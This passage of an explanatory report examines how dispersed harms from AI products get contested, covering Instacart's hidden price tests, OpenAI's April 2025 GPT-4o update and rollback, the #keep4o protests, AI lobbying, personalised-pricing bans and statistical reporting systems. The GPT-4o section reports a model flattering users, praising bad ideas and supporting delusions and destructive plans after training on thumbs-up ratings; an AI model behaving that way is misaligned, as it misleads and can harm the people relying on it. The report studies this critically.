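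Even then, shoppers as a group could lose. Their total loss is how much more they paid than they would have without the tests, and no public data show this. The tests could also lead to higher prices after they ended. If people bought as many crackers at $4.89 as at $3.99, the shop would have a good reason to charge everyone $4.89, and shoppers who compared their screens would then find no difference.

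Instacart said that it assigned prices at random and used no personal data. The study partly supports this, because age, race, gender, income and previous use of Instacart did not explain who saw higher prices. But 193 people are too few to rule out a small effect. Gardner and Gedye point out that the patents behind the software describe grouping customers by income and buying habits. Instacart said the patents were worded too broadly in order to keep its options open. It also acknowledged that brands advertising on its platform may use data on people's behaviour to decide who gets discounts.

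### How the comparison worked

A shopper looking at a $4.89 box of crackers could not tell that other people were seeing $3.99. Even two friends who compared their phones could easily have missed it. Based on the shares in the table, two shoppers chosen at random would have seen the same price 45% of the time, and friends who saw different prices might have blamed a coupon or a price change between orders.

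The researchers ruled out most of these explanations by having everyone shop at the same store at the same moment. They did not need many people. The in-person test produced only 14 usable submissions, and its results matched those of the video calls. At $30 an hour, an hour from each of the 437 volunteers was worth about $13,000. That excludes the researchers' own time, but it is still a tiny sum for a company that handled nearly 300 million orders in 2024.

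The comparison also helped establish who was responsible. A shopper who thought Target had overcharged them would probably have complained to Target. But Target told the researchers that it had no business relationship with Instacart and did not set the prices there. Instacart then acknowledged that it copied Target's public prices, added its own charge, and had been testing how large to make that charge, though it said the tests had ended. It acknowledged this before the study came out, in response to questions from researchers who already had the screenshots.

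### Thirteen days in December

The researchers published their findings on 9 December 2025, and Consumer Reports' *Instacart Stops Pricing Tests on Its Platform Amid Outrage From Customers* describes the response. A senator announced a bill against personalised pricing the same day, and at least 12 members of Congress wrote to Instacart or the FTC over the next two weeks. On 17 December, Reuters reported that the FTC had begun an investigation. More than 42,000 people signed Consumer Reports' petition *Investigate Instacart's AI pricing of groceries* (2025), though some may have done so later.

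On 22 December Instacart announced that it was ending all item price tests immediately. Two families ordering the same items from the same store at the same time would now see the same prices. Retailers could still charge different prices at different stores, and Instacart told Consumer Reports that retailers and food brands could keep testing promotions and discounts. A shop can learn much the same thing about whether customers will pay $4.89 for an item by offering some of them 90 cents off.

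It is hard to say which pressure led Instacart to end its pricing tests. Groundwork Collaborative's *Facing Backlash and FTC Probe, Instacart Ends Pricing Experiments* (2025) credits the think tank's own research, the public outcry and the threat of FTC action. It adds that the share price "plummeted", but RTTNews reports that the shares closed down only 1.53% on the day after news of the investigation. Instacart said it had listened to its customers. The FTC had sent the company a formal demand for information about Eversight, according to the law firm Mintz (2025), but no court or regulator had ordered it to end the tests.

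Instacart's announcement did not mention refunds for people who had paid the higher prices, and the company declined to say how many customers the tests had affected. The $60 million in refunds it agreed to pay that same month settled a separate case, in which the FTC had accused it of advertising free delivery while charging fees, and of enrolling people in paid subscriptions after a free trial without telling them clearly.

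In January 2026 New York's attorney general demanded records of the tests, and Instacart replied that it believed it was complying with the state's disclosure law, Insurance Journal reports. In October the FTC ordered nine companies, including Instacart, Uber and Delta, to explain how they set prices. James (2026), in *Full list of companies FTC probing over "personalized pricing"*, notes that the FTC is conducting a study and has not found that any of them broke the law.

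### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Instacart offered its tests for about two years before anyone made it stop. OpenAI withdrew a faulty update to ChatGPT within days.

OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. The new version flattered users far more than the old one. VentureBeat (2025) reports that users, AI experts and former executives complained that it praised almost any idea, and even supported delusions and destructive plans. On Sunday night OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

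OpenAI had not drawn attention to the update because it expected the change to be subtle, but people noticed. Unlike a personalised price, an absurdly enthusiastic answer looks wrong even without another answer to compare it with. One screenshot is enough to show other people the problem, and they can check it by putting a silly idea to the chatbot themselves. It was also clear that OpenAI was responsible.

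OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains why the company released the update. During training, OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believes this and other changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. The new model did well on OpenAI's standard tests, but none of the tests used to decide on its release measured sycophancy. A small group of users who tried the model before its release liked it, so OpenAI overruled some expert testers who felt its behaviour was slightly off.

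This is to be expected, given the experiments in which people rated flattering replies more highly than critical ones. Asking more users the same question would probably not have helped, because each user judged a conversation in which they were the one being praised. People who saw the screenshots were looking at praise for somebody else's bad idea.

The public complaints may not have been the only reason for the rollback. OpenAI says it was watching usage and user feedback over the weekend, so it might have acted without the complaints, though perhaps more slowly. Many of the complaints were also not contestation in the strict sense, since people posted and mocked examples without demanding anything in particular. Pi and colleagues excluded general online discussion for this reason, so their sample can miss harms that a company fixes before anyone makes a formal demand, as well as harms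 that nobody contests.

### Harms that build up slowly

In its explanation, OpenAI also mentioned harms that develop more gradually, listing emotional over-reliance among the risks of a sycophantic model. It acknowledged that its research on this risk was not yet part of its pre-release checks. In an earlier statement, which Willison (2025) quotes, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

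Someone who gradually comes to rely on a chatbot may get only kind, reasonable replies and give each one a thumbs up, so they have no bad reply to screenshot. If they see less of their friends a year later, they may not connect this with the chatbot. They could be right not to, because people who are already lonely may be more likely to use chatbots. Even a researcher with full access to the conversations would need to compare many users over a long time to tell cause from effect.

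The rollback removed the most extreme flattery but did not settle the problem. It restored an earlier version of GPT-4o, a model that The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) describes as known for a people-pleasing style. GPT-4o remained the default until August 2025, and the next large protest over it came from people who wanted to keep it.

### The protest over GPT-4o's withdrawal

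When OpenAI introduced GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. So many paying customers objected that the company reversed the decision within 24 hours, according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*. OpenAI (2026) later explained that some subscribers had needed more time to move their work to the new model and preferred GPT-4o's manner.

Some of these users felt they had lost a great deal. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) analyses 1,482 social media posts from the #Keep4o protest. About 27% expressed an emotional attachment to the model, such as companionship. Other people had spent a long time learning to get good results from GPT-4o and had built their work around it. Many objected most to having no choice. "I want to be able to pick who I talk to," one wrote.

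On 29 January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. Users organised again, this time clearly to contest the decision. One petition, *Demand OpenAI Preserve Permanent Access to GPT-4o for Paid Subscribers*, asked for a setting that would let subscribers keep using the model indefinitely. PiunikaWeb (2026) reported plans for street protests at OpenAI's headquarters in San Francisco. In *#keep4o COMMUNITY PRESS RELEASE* (2026), the #keep4o movement accused the company of breaking promises about how long the model would last and how much notice users would get. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) sorted roughly 57,000 posts about the controversy by theme. About 11% concerned collective action, such as circulating petitions, and almost 10% concerned users' rights and the governance of AI.

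OpenAI removed GPT-4o on schedule and said that only 0.1% of users still chose it on a given day. That figure probably understates the model's popularity among people who could choose it, since OpenAI had restored it only for paying customers. It could also represent a lot of people, since 0.1% of the 500 million weekly ChatGPT users OpenAI reported in April 2025 is 500,000.

The protest fits well with the idea that people weigh a loss against the effort of contesting it. These users noticed the loss at once, knew who had caused it, and cared enough to spend many hours fighting it. Someone who would not spend two hours pursuing a $30 refund might spend days trying to keep what they saw as a companion.

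The protests against GPT-4o's withdrawal also show why the number of complaints is a poor measure of harm. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) relays one researcher's warning that a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its withdrawal, which makes their attachment a safety concern. On that view, some of the protesters were the people GPT-4o had affected most. They might answer that they are adults who know what helps them, and those who had lost a working method rather than a companion had an ordinary consumer complaint. But a company that counted complaints would have learned only that the withdrawal hurt people, and very little about whether keeping the model available had also hurt them.

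### Where each challenge could have failed

The three challenges faced different obstacles at the four points where a loss can escape correction:

| | Instacart's price tests | April 2025 update | Withdrawal of GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noticing the loss | Needed shoppers to compare prices at the same moment | Obvious from a single answer | Immediate |
| Tracing it | Shoppers could easily blame the shop | Clearly OpenAI | Clearly OpenAI |
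| Making a demand | Consumer groups, then politicians | Mostly complaints, few formal demands | Petitions and an organised campaign |
| Finding a forum | Press, Congress and the FTC, but no order to stop | Press and social media | Press and social media |
| Cost of reversing | End a service that ten retailers used | Restore the previous version | Keep running an old model |
| Result | Tests ended 13 days after publication | Rollback began within four days | Reversed in a day in August 2025, but not in 2026 |

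Instacart's customers did not get past the first point. Once the researchers had noticed the harm and traced it, the remaining points took less than two weeks. GPT-4o's users got past the first three points without help but still lost in 2026, because nobody with power over OpenAI took up their demand.

How easily an organisation can change course seems to matter a great deal. Instacart gave up one kind of test and kept others. In April 2025 OpenAI already had the previous version of GPT-4o and needed only a day to restore it. Pi and colleagues found the same pattern in four challenges that succeeded within a year, including those over A-level grades and NEDA's chatbot. The British government could use teachers' grades instead, and NEDA could switch the chatbot off. But the harm in these cases was also easy to see and trace, so it is unclear how much having an easy alternative contributed.

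The two protests over GPT-4o's withdrawal make a slightly better comparison, because the company, the model and the main demand were the same. In August 2025 OpenAI only had to bring back a model it had been offering days earlier, whereas in 2026 it would have had to maintain an ageing model indefinitely for a small group. The situations also differed because, by 2026, many users had moved on and OpenAI said its newer models had improved.

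None of these deployers had to give up anything close to the $300 million a year in the worked example. Instacart has not published what it earned from the tests, but it ended them five days after news of the FTC's investigation. A company that depended on a hidden overcharge for much of its profit would have a stronger reason to wait out two weeks of bad publicity, refund the people who complained and keep the price.

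## Lobbying, laws and votes: when dispersed losers win in politics

A company can wait out bad publicity and refund the few people who complain, but a law is much harder to wait out. A ban on the $30 overcharge would protect all 10 million users, including those who never noticed it. But somebody has to persuade legislators to pass the ban, and the company will lobby against it to keep its $300 million.

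### Why economists expect companies to win

The economist Anthony Downs argued in *An Economic Theory of Democracy* (1957) that most voters have good reason to know little about politics. Finding out which candidate would stop the overcharge takes time, and one vote almost never decides an election, so the information is of almost no use to the voter. Economists call this rational ignorance. Unlike a rationally apathetic user, who knows about a loss and lets it go, a rationally ignorant voter never looks for it.

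Elections also bundle issues. Shareholders vote on one proposal at a time, but voters choose between candidates who also disagree about taxes, abortion and schools, so someone who hates the overcharge may still vote for a candidate who would allow it.

Companies have better reasons than consumers to follow legislation. Downs pointed out that people earn their money in one field and spend it in many. A firm that sells pricing software will closely read a bill about pricing software, whereas shoppers would have to follow bills about groceries, phones, rent and everything else they pay for.

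George Stigler built on this in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971). According to ProMarket (2021), a University of Chicago publication, he took from Olson the idea that a compact group of producers will organise better than a large group of consumers. Stigler concluded that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry". One of his examples was the US Civil Aeronautics Board, which had not allowed any new major airline since it was created in 1938. People now call it regulatory capture when a regulator serves the industry it is supposed to supervise. Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that Stigler never used the phrase.

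A later essay in ProMarket lists overclaiming first among the article's weaknesses. The airline example supports that criticism, because Congress opened the market to new airlines in 1978 even though most existing airlines objected.

Sam Peltzman's *Toward a More General Theory of Regulation* (1976) explains why an industry rarely gets everything it wants. A politician gains support from a company when its profit (π) rises and loses support from customers when the price (p) rises. If M is the politician's total support, the best price for the politician is the one at which

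M_π × dπ/dp = −M_p

The left side is the support the politician gains from the company by letting the price rise a little, and the right side is the support lost among customers. At the price that earns the most profit, a small increase adds nothing to profit, so the left side is zero. Customers still resent the increase, so the politician chooses a lower price.

Suppose 50,000 of the 10 million users leave for every dollar of overcharge. The company earns the most by overcharging $100, when 5 million users remain and it collects $500 million. At $90, it would collect $495 million from 5.5 million users. A $90 cap would therefore cost the company only $5 million and save $50 million for the 5 million users who would have stayed at $100. A ban would cost the company the full $500 million. On Peltzman's theory, politicians will find the cap much easier to pass than the ban.

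Peltzman also notes that rules that benefit the public can favour large companies. The economics blog Conversable Economist (2022) gives his examples: established drug makers can afford the trials that US regulators require more easily than small ones can, and many small banks closed after the 2010 financial reforms. Safety tests for AI could favour the largest developers in the same way.

Gary Becker proposed another limit on what companies can get. In *A Theory of Competition among Pressure Groups for Political Influence* (1983), he argued that the more a policy wastes, the harder it is to defend, because the losers have more reason to fight it than the winners have to keep it. The $30 overcharge wastes little, since users lose about what the company gains. The earlier support chatbot takes up $100 million worth of users' time and saves the company $20 million. The company would spend at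 most $20 million to protect it, while users together would gain by spending anything up to $100 million to stop it. But each user has only $10 at stake, so this limit protects them only if somebody can organise them.

### Wilson's four kinds of politics

The political scientist James Q. Wilson thought that Stigler had described only one kind of politics. In *The Politics of Regulation* (1980), he sorted policies by whether a small group or the general public would gain, and which of them would pay. AI disputes fall into all four of his categories:

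| | A small group pays | The public pays |
|---|---|---|
| **A small group gains** | Interest-group politics: record labels against AI developers over the use of music for training | Client politics: a tax exemption for data centres |
| **The public gains** | Entrepreneurial politics: a ban on personalised pricing | Majoritarian politics: lessons about AI in every school, paid for out of general taxes |

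Stigler's theory works best for client politics. Texas exempts data centres from sales tax, and *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026) cites an estimated cost of nearly $3.3 billion. That is about $100 per resident, and few residents could have named the exemption when it passed.

Both sides organise in interest-group politics. According to Bloomberg Government, the Recording Industry Association of America paid lobbyists more than $1 million in 2025, about as much as some large technology companies did.

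A law against the $30 overcharge belongs in the entrepreneurial category, where Downs and Stigler would expect the public to lose. Wilson agreed that such laws are hard to pass but noted that many had passed. He credited policy entrepreneurs, who take up the cause of an unorganised public, often by using a scandal to put the industry on the defensive. Ralph Nader did this for car safety. General Motors hired detectives to investigate him, the Senate found out, and Congress passed a safety law in 1966.

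Trumbull goes further in *Strength in Numbers* (2012), arguing that weak interests often win. He thinks their main difficulty is convincing legislators that their aims are more legitimate than the industry's, and that organising is less of an obstacle. They succeed by forming what he calls legitimacy coalitions, in which activists, regulators and some companies unite around a story about the public good. His case studies of several industries in several countries can show that consumers sometimes win without many of them organising, but not how often they win.

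Coalitions also fail. Stanford Social Innovation Review's *Power to the Partners* describes a seven-year study of 1,700 American coalitions for social, racial and economic justice, in which only certain kinds consistently succeeded.

### What AI companies spend

Companies employ most of the people who lobby on AI. *Generative Influence* (Tanglis and O'Grady, 2026), a study of federal lobbying records done for the consumer-advocacy group Public Citizen, found that 3,570 people lobbied on AI in 2025, about a quarter of all federal lobbyists. Many worked for several clients. If each client is counted separately, companies and their trade groups hired AI lobbyists 5,016 times, while unions, universities and advocacy groups hired them 1,094 times.

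These lobbyists also work on other subjects, so the totals exaggerate how much lobbying is about AI. The ratio of more than four to one still gives some idea of whom legislators hear from. The clients include companies that build AI and companies that use it, such as Walmart, which hired 28 of the lobbyists.

Lobbying firms earned almost $130 million from AI work in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Companies Spend Record Amount on Lobbying* (2026). Issue One's *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day* (2026) reports that 11 large technology companies and their trade associations spent $41.8 million on federal lobbying of all kinds in the first half of 2026, a rate of about $84 million a year. That annual figure is less than a third of what the deployer in the worked example makes from a single overcharge. The 10 million users could match a year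 of this spending for $8.40 each, but none of them has much reason to pay.

Heavy lobbying can also be a sign that an industry is under political pressure. OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent about $7.5 million on lobbying between July and September 2026, 61% more than a year earlier, according to POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026). The head of one campaign group told POGO that AI companies were spending so much because Americans were demanding regulation. POGO also notes that some of the companies want more oversight, so not all of the lobbying is against regulation.

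Campaign money is also divided. Much of it goes through super PACs, committees that can spend unlimited sums on American elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) describes two networks. Leading the Future, whose donors include OpenAI's president and the founders of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, wants light regulation and a national law that overrides state laws. Public First, which has significant backing from Anthropic, wants stronger safeguards. AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 congressional races in the 2026 elections.

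The most expensive race was a Democratic primary in New York City. Leading the Future, which wanted less regulation, spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, who had co-written a state AI safety law called the RAISE Act. Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who was not an ally of the industry either and also campaigned on AI safety.

In the general election, committees linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, whose opponent called her "Data Center Darline". She lost, but so did many other Republicans, so her defeat is weak evidence of how AI affected the vote.

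Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, found that only 5% of the AI networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races by late October. Campaign-finance observers told him that the industry had realised how unpopular it was. Spending on safe seats can still help a company, because the winner may remember who helped. Donors may also hope that attacking a candidate who wrote a bill they oppose will discourage other legislators from writing similar ones, and election results would not show whether it did.

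### Laws that companies stopped or weakened

In 2026 New York's legislature voted almost unanimously to make AI services warn users that the answers may be wrong. Campbell (2026), in *NY Gov. Hochul vetoes bill that would have required AI accuracy warnings*, reports that Netflix and trade groups representing companies such as OpenAI and Meta lobbied against the bill. Governor Kathy Hochul vetoed it in November. She said it would have covered art and fiction as well as facts, and might have violated the right to free speech.

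The order of events fits Stigler's theory. Legislators took the popular side in a public vote, and the industry got its way once the decision passed to Governor Hochul alone. But her objection may have been sincere, and the public may not have lost much, since general warnings did little to change people's behaviour in the experiments with AI products. She had also already signed a law limiting the chatbot features available to children (Lewis 2026, *Here’s where key legislation stands with Gov. Kathy Hochul*). Protecting children was the more sympathetic cause, and it did better, as Trumbull would expect.

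Companies can also win when a law passes late or in a weaker form. The EU postponed its high-risk AI rules, and Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 only after legislators agreed to changes, including a cut in the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million. Members of the US Congress have introduced at least 99 bills on AI since January 2025, according to POGO, but Tanglis and O'Grady wrote in early 2026 that Congress had not regulated AI in any meaningful way. This inaction is weak evidence of industry power, because most bills in Congress fail whatever their subject.

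### The 99–1 vote

The industry suffered its biggest defeat in Congress in July 2025, when the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a provision from President Trump's spending bill that would have stopped states from regulating AI for ten years. Technology companies had pushed for the provision, according to Issue One. States that refused to comply would have lost money for broadband.

The House of Representatives had passed the same bill, including a version of the moratorium, by 215 votes to 214. Marjorie Taylor Greene, who voted for it, later said she had not known about the moratorium and would have voted against the bill if she had. Even legislators can be rationally ignorant of one provision in a thousand pages. The moratorium passed the House as part of a larger bill but failed when senators had to vote on it alone.

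The argument was less one-sided than the vote count suggests. Ted Cruz, the moratorium's main sponsor in the Senate, voted to remove it once it was clear he would lose. Days earlier, he had nearly secured a five-year compromise.

Issue One credits civil-society groups and key lawmakers with the result. Their allies had concentrated interests. State governors and attorneys general wanted to keep their powers, and musicians wanted to keep state laws against AI imitations of their voices. This makes the case a good example of a legitimacy coalition, but less clearly a victory for people with only a few dollars at stake. The dispute continued that December, when Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws.

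### Laws against personalised pricing

Personalised pricing comes much closer to the $30 example. Legislators often call it surveillance pricing, meaning that a company uses someone's personal data to decide what to charge them. Smalley (2026), in *NYC to bar surveillance pricing as momentum for bans grows nationwide*, reports that New Jersey, Connecticut and Maryland already have bans on the books. These are the most recent additions:

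| Place | Status in mid-November 2026 | Covers | Still allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seattle | Signed in October, in force from 1 September 2027 | Grocers with at least 20 shops worldwide | Loyalty schemes and group discounts |
| New York City | Council approved it 44–5 on 12 November, not yet law | Most businesses | Genuine, transparent discounts and rewards |
| New York State | Legislature passed it in June, governor had not signed it | Use of personal data to set prices | Digital price tags |

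The details of Seattle's law come from the law firm Wiley's *Personalized Pricing Scrutiny Expands as FTC Previews Activity*, which also says the New York City bill had exceptions for some credit and insurance products. *NY lawmakers vote to ban ‘surveillance pricing,’ but digital price tags survive* (Campbell, 2026) covers the New York state bill, and Smalley reports that its supporters fear Hochul will sign it only in a weaker form. A similar California bill was still waiting for a vote in August, according to CBS News' *California lawmaker pushes to ban AI-powered surveillance pricing before legislative deadline* (2026), and California is not on Smalley's list of states with bans in November.

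So several legislatures have voted by wide margins to side with shoppers against large retailers over losses of a few dollars at a time. Downs and Stigler would not have predicted that. Peltzman's theory fits better, because most of these laws leave companies some leeway.

The exemption for discounts could be large. A shop that wants to charge some people $3.99 for crackers and others $4.89 can set the price at $4.89 for everyone and send a 90-cent coupon to the customers who would otherwise not buy. Everyone then pays what they would have paid under personalised pricing. New York City's requirement that discounts be transparent makes this harder, but how much harder will depend on what the city accepts as transparent.

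The laws also target personal data, which Instacart said its price tests did not use. If that is true, such a ban would not have stopped those tests, which did much to draw public attention to the issue.

Legislators acted without knowing how common personalised pricing is. Smalley writes that grocers, airlines and ride-hailing companies are widely thought to use it but that public evidence is limited. New York's council relied partly on a whistleblower from a ride-hailing company, who said its app charged people more when their phone batteries were low. Stories like this helped make the practice seem unfair, and in Trumbull's account that perception matters more than a precise estimate of the loss.

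Banning personalised prices on thin evidence could hurt some customers. Personalised prices can be lower for people who would not buy at the standard price, some of whom are poor. A ban might lead a shop to charge everyone a price in between, which would help customers who had been paying more but hurt those who had been paying less. The law's exemption for discounts protects some of the customers who would be hurt, but it is also the part companies can most easily exploit.

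### The votes on data centres

On 3 November 2026, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on whether to restrict data centres (Political Wire, *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure*, 2026). They voted against the data centres in 40 of the 41 (Stanciuc, *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes*, 2026).

*Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026) names electricity costs, land use and local control as voters' main concerns. *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) adds pollution, and says that Black environmental organisers had been fighting such projects for years. Some voters also objected to subsidies for the projects. A Texan organiser told Ruddock that people in rural counties had noticed that politicians closing their schools for lack of money were "also giving billions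 to data centers".

These votes are weaker evidence about small, widely spread losses than they first appear. A data centre can bring noise, traffic and demand for water to one town, so residents may have a lot at stake. They also know each other and can meet, like the villagers in Ostrom's studies. And a measure usually gets onto the ballot because enough people already oppose the project, so the 41 towns were probably more hostile to data centres than average.

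A local vote does little about electricity costs, the part of the burden that is spread widely. If a developer moves to another town on the same grid, the town that refused it avoids the noise but may still pay higher electricity bills.

### Why these campaigns won

The campaigns against personalised pricing and data centres both started from prices that people already watch. Most households know roughly what they pay for groceries and electricity, and they notice when it goes up. They may be wrong about the cause, since food and power can become more expensive for reasons unrelated to AI. But a sponsor who offers them an explanation does not have to convince them that they have lost money.

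Each campaign also had people who were paid to work on it or had their own reasons to care. Consumer Reports helped pass New York City's bill. Sam Levine, who runs the city department that will enforce it, argued for it publicly, which put a regulator on the same side as activists, as in Trumbull's coalitions. Clyde Vanel and Kristen Gonzalez, the sponsors of New York's bill on AI warnings, introduced it after Meta's chatbot invented sexual-harassment allegations against them and other legislators. This was more serious than the little time most people lose to a chatbot's wrong answer, and as legislators they could write a bill in response.

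Supporting a campaign took ordinary people very little effort. The data-centre measures were on the same ballot as the elections for Congress, so anyone voting for a senator needed only another minute to vote on a data centre. Shoppers in New York had to do nothing, because council members voted on their behalf.

Many of the losses in the experiments with AI products have none of these advantages. Flattery doesn't add a charge to a household's bills, and the harm from a shopping assistant that praises sponsored books isn't concentrated in any one town. A customer whose provider reports too many tokens sees a higher bill but has no usual price to compare it with. A politician could still take up one of these causes after a scandal, as Congress did with car safety, but someone would have to uncover the scandal first.

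### Concern and priority

*These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms* (Rouhandeh, 2026) cites a September 2026 CNN poll in which more than 75% of Americans had fears or concerns about AI's growth, and reports that seven in ten oppose building data centres in their community. The answers depend on the question. In a Pew survey from March, only about a third said data centres did more harm than good for the environment, energy costs and local quality of life (Fortune, 2026). People can think data centres are useful overall and still not want to live near one.

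These questions cover only AI, so the answers don't show whether people care about it more than rent or immigration. A politician needs to know how many people would change their vote. Suppose 75% of voters dislike a practice but only 2% would switch candidates over it. A candidate who defends the practice would lose at most four points of margin. That could decide a close race but not a safe seat, where the candidate might prefer the industry's donations.

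*Three questions that will define AI's political power* (Curi, 2026) called the 2026 elections the first test of voters' feelings about the AI race. The ballot measures showed those feelings much more clearly than the contests between candidates did. Someone who ranks data centres twentieth among the country's problems will still vote against one in a ballot measure, so direct votes register concern about an issue even when it is nobody's priority.

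The United States, however, has no national referendum, and citizens can propose laws by petition in only about half the states. Companies can use the process too. In 2020 Uber, Lyft, DoorDash and other app companies spent about $200 million on Proposition 22, a California ballot measure that let them keep treating their drivers as contractors instead of employees. Their opponents, mainly unions, spent about a tenth as much, and the measure passed with nearly 59% of the vote.

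## Pooling users' reports and data

New York's council members learned about personalised pricing from a whistleblower, and Instacart's critics had a few hundred screenshots from volunteers. A permanent reporting system would let people submit such evidence whenever they came across it, and could combine reports that prove little on their own into a case against the deployer. Users can also pool the data they generate, either to change what an AI system learns or to bargain over who may use the data.

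### How a reporting system works

Dai, Raji and colleagues (2026), in *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, propose permanent reporting systems for AI. Each would cover one AI system, such as a chatbot or a bank's loan algorithm. Anyone in its affected population could report, which might include a chatbot user's relatives or the patients of a doctor who uses AI. An organisation called the administrator runs the process, which has three steps:

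1. People report specific experiences that they think were harmful.
2. The administrator combines the reports over time to work out how the system behaves.
3. If the combined reports meet a certain condition, the administrator acts.

One customer's complaint that a bot wrongly refused a refund may describe a fluke, so the condition in the third step concerns a pattern across many reports. Most existing schemes lack the later steps. Public databases of AI incidents collect news stories about every kind of AI system, which makes it hard to learn much about any one system. Companies that pay people to find flaws usually fix each flaw separately. Dai and colleagues know of no public reporting system in mainstream use that takes all three steps for AI.

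A lot depends on who runs the pool. The company that operates the AI can check reports against its own records, see whether a problem began with a particular update, and reverse the update. But it can also ignore the results or keep them to itself.

The administrator could instead be a client of the AI supplier. Dai and colleagues describe a hospital system that collects doctors' reports of mistakes by software that writes up their appointments. The hospital can't rewrite the software, but it can warn its staff and put pressure on the supplier. This works because the hospital also wants accurate notes. A shop that rents pricing software would have much less reason to collect reports of overcharging.

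A regulator or charity doesn't profit from harms like the $30 overcharge, so it is a natural choice to run a pool of users' reports about them. But it sees little beyond those reports and can't change the AI system itself, so it has to rely on the press, the courts or whatever legal powers it has.

### Turning reports into evidence

In *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*, Dai, Gradu and colleagues (2025) developed a statistical method for the second step. It looks for groups that appear in the reports more often than expected for their size.

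Suppose a shopping app has 10 million users, 20% of whom live in rural areas and the rest in cities, and it overcharges some of them. If rural and city users are equally likely to be overcharged and equally likely to report it, about 20% of the reports will come from rural users. The administrator might use that share as the baseline and decide to raise an alarm if the rural share is more than 1.5 times as high, or 30%.

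The first few reports could easily exceed 30% by luck. Checking again after every new report makes matters worse, because an administrator who checks often enough will eventually see an alarming streak. A sequential test allows for this by requiring a wide margin at first and a narrower one as reports build up. In one version, the alarm goes off after t reports if the number from the group reaches

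t × β × μ + ½ × √(2.07 × t × ln(k × (2 + log₂ t)² / r))

Here μ is the group's share of users, β is the chosen multiple (1.5 in this case), k is the number of groups the administrator is testing, and r is the accepted risk of ever raising a false alarm about any of them. With two groups and a 10% risk, the formula gives these thresholds for rural users:

| Reports so far | Rural reports needed | Share of all reports |
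|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | 50% |
| 400 | 160 | 40% |
| 1,000 | 365 | 36.5% |
| 10,000 | 3,210 | 32.1% |

If 40% of reports come from rural users, the alarm will go off after about 400 reports.

The alarm shows that rural users report more, which is not the same as suffering more. Suppose the administrator has 500 reports, 200 of them rural. Two quite different situations could have produced them:

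| | Rural users | Urban users |
|---|---|---|
| Reports received | 200 | 300 |
| **If the app treats rural users worse** | | |
| Users overcharged | 160,000 (8%) | 340,000 (4.25%) |
| Reports per 100,000 overcharges | 125 | 88 |
| **If the app treats everyone alike** | | |
| Users overcharged | 100,000 (5%) | 400,000 (5%) |
| Reports per 100,000 overcharges | 200 | 75 |

The reports alone cannot show which is true. Dai and colleagues make the assumption explicit. If a group files at most b times as many reports per harm as the average, an alarm at β means that the group suffers harm at least β/b times as often as the average. For example, if the administrator is confident that rural users are at most 25% more likely to report an overcharge, an alarm at 1.5 means that the app overcharges them at least 1.2 times as often as the average user. If they might be twice as likely to report, the same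 alarm does not show that they are overcharged more often than average.

The method would also miss the original $30 overcharge. Because the overcharge falls on all 10 million users alike, each group would send in its usual share of reports. To catch a loss like that, an administrator would need to compare the total number of reports with a normal total, such as the one before the last update.

### Tests on vaccine and mortgage data

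Dai and colleagues tried three versions of the test on reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, after COVID-19 vaccination. The reports came from VAERS, the US government's system for collecting suspected side effects. Researchers already knew that the risk was concentrated in young men, so the team could check how soon the test would have identified that group.

With the alarm set at twice the baseline, the three versions flagged men aged 18 to 29 after 34 to 69 reports, totals reached between 22 February and 28 March 2021. They flagged boys aged 12 to 17 in May, when regulators first allowed the vaccine for children aged 12 to 15.

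However, the researchers had the advantage of knowing which side effect to look for. Vaccine makers and health professionals also have to report some problems to VAERS, whereas a chatbot's users have no such duty.

The second test used US mortgage applications from 2019, in which journalists had found racial disparities. Nobody had filed reports, so Dai and colleagues simulated them. They wanted to find groups that lenders often refused even when applicants had healthy levels of debt. Applicants with healthy finances, who had the best reason to complain, were the most likely to report a refusal in one simulation and the least likely in another.

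With the alarm set at 1.2 times the baseline, the version of the test that performed best overall needed an average of 638 reports to flag a group in the first simulation and 403 in the second. In both cases, the first group it flagged had been treated badly, with about 1.7 times the average rate of such refusals. The data covered 183,000 applicants, so one report from every 290 would have been enough. A reporting system can work even if very few people use it, as long as those who do are not too misleading a sample.

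Results were worse in some other runs. A quicker version of the test, with the alarm set at 1.6, flagged groups whose true rate averaged only 1.05 times the norm when the wrong people did most of the reporting. Setting the alarm at 1.8 made the best version more reliable but raised the number of reports it needed to between about 4,600 and 16,400. The method also takes longer to detect harm to small groups than equal harm to large ones.

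### What reporting systems have changed

Four existing systems show what can happen after people send in reports. Only the second and third depend on ordinary people noticing that a company has treated them badly.

| System | What people send in | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| VAERS | Suspected side effects of vaccines | Researchers identified side effects and who was most at risk |
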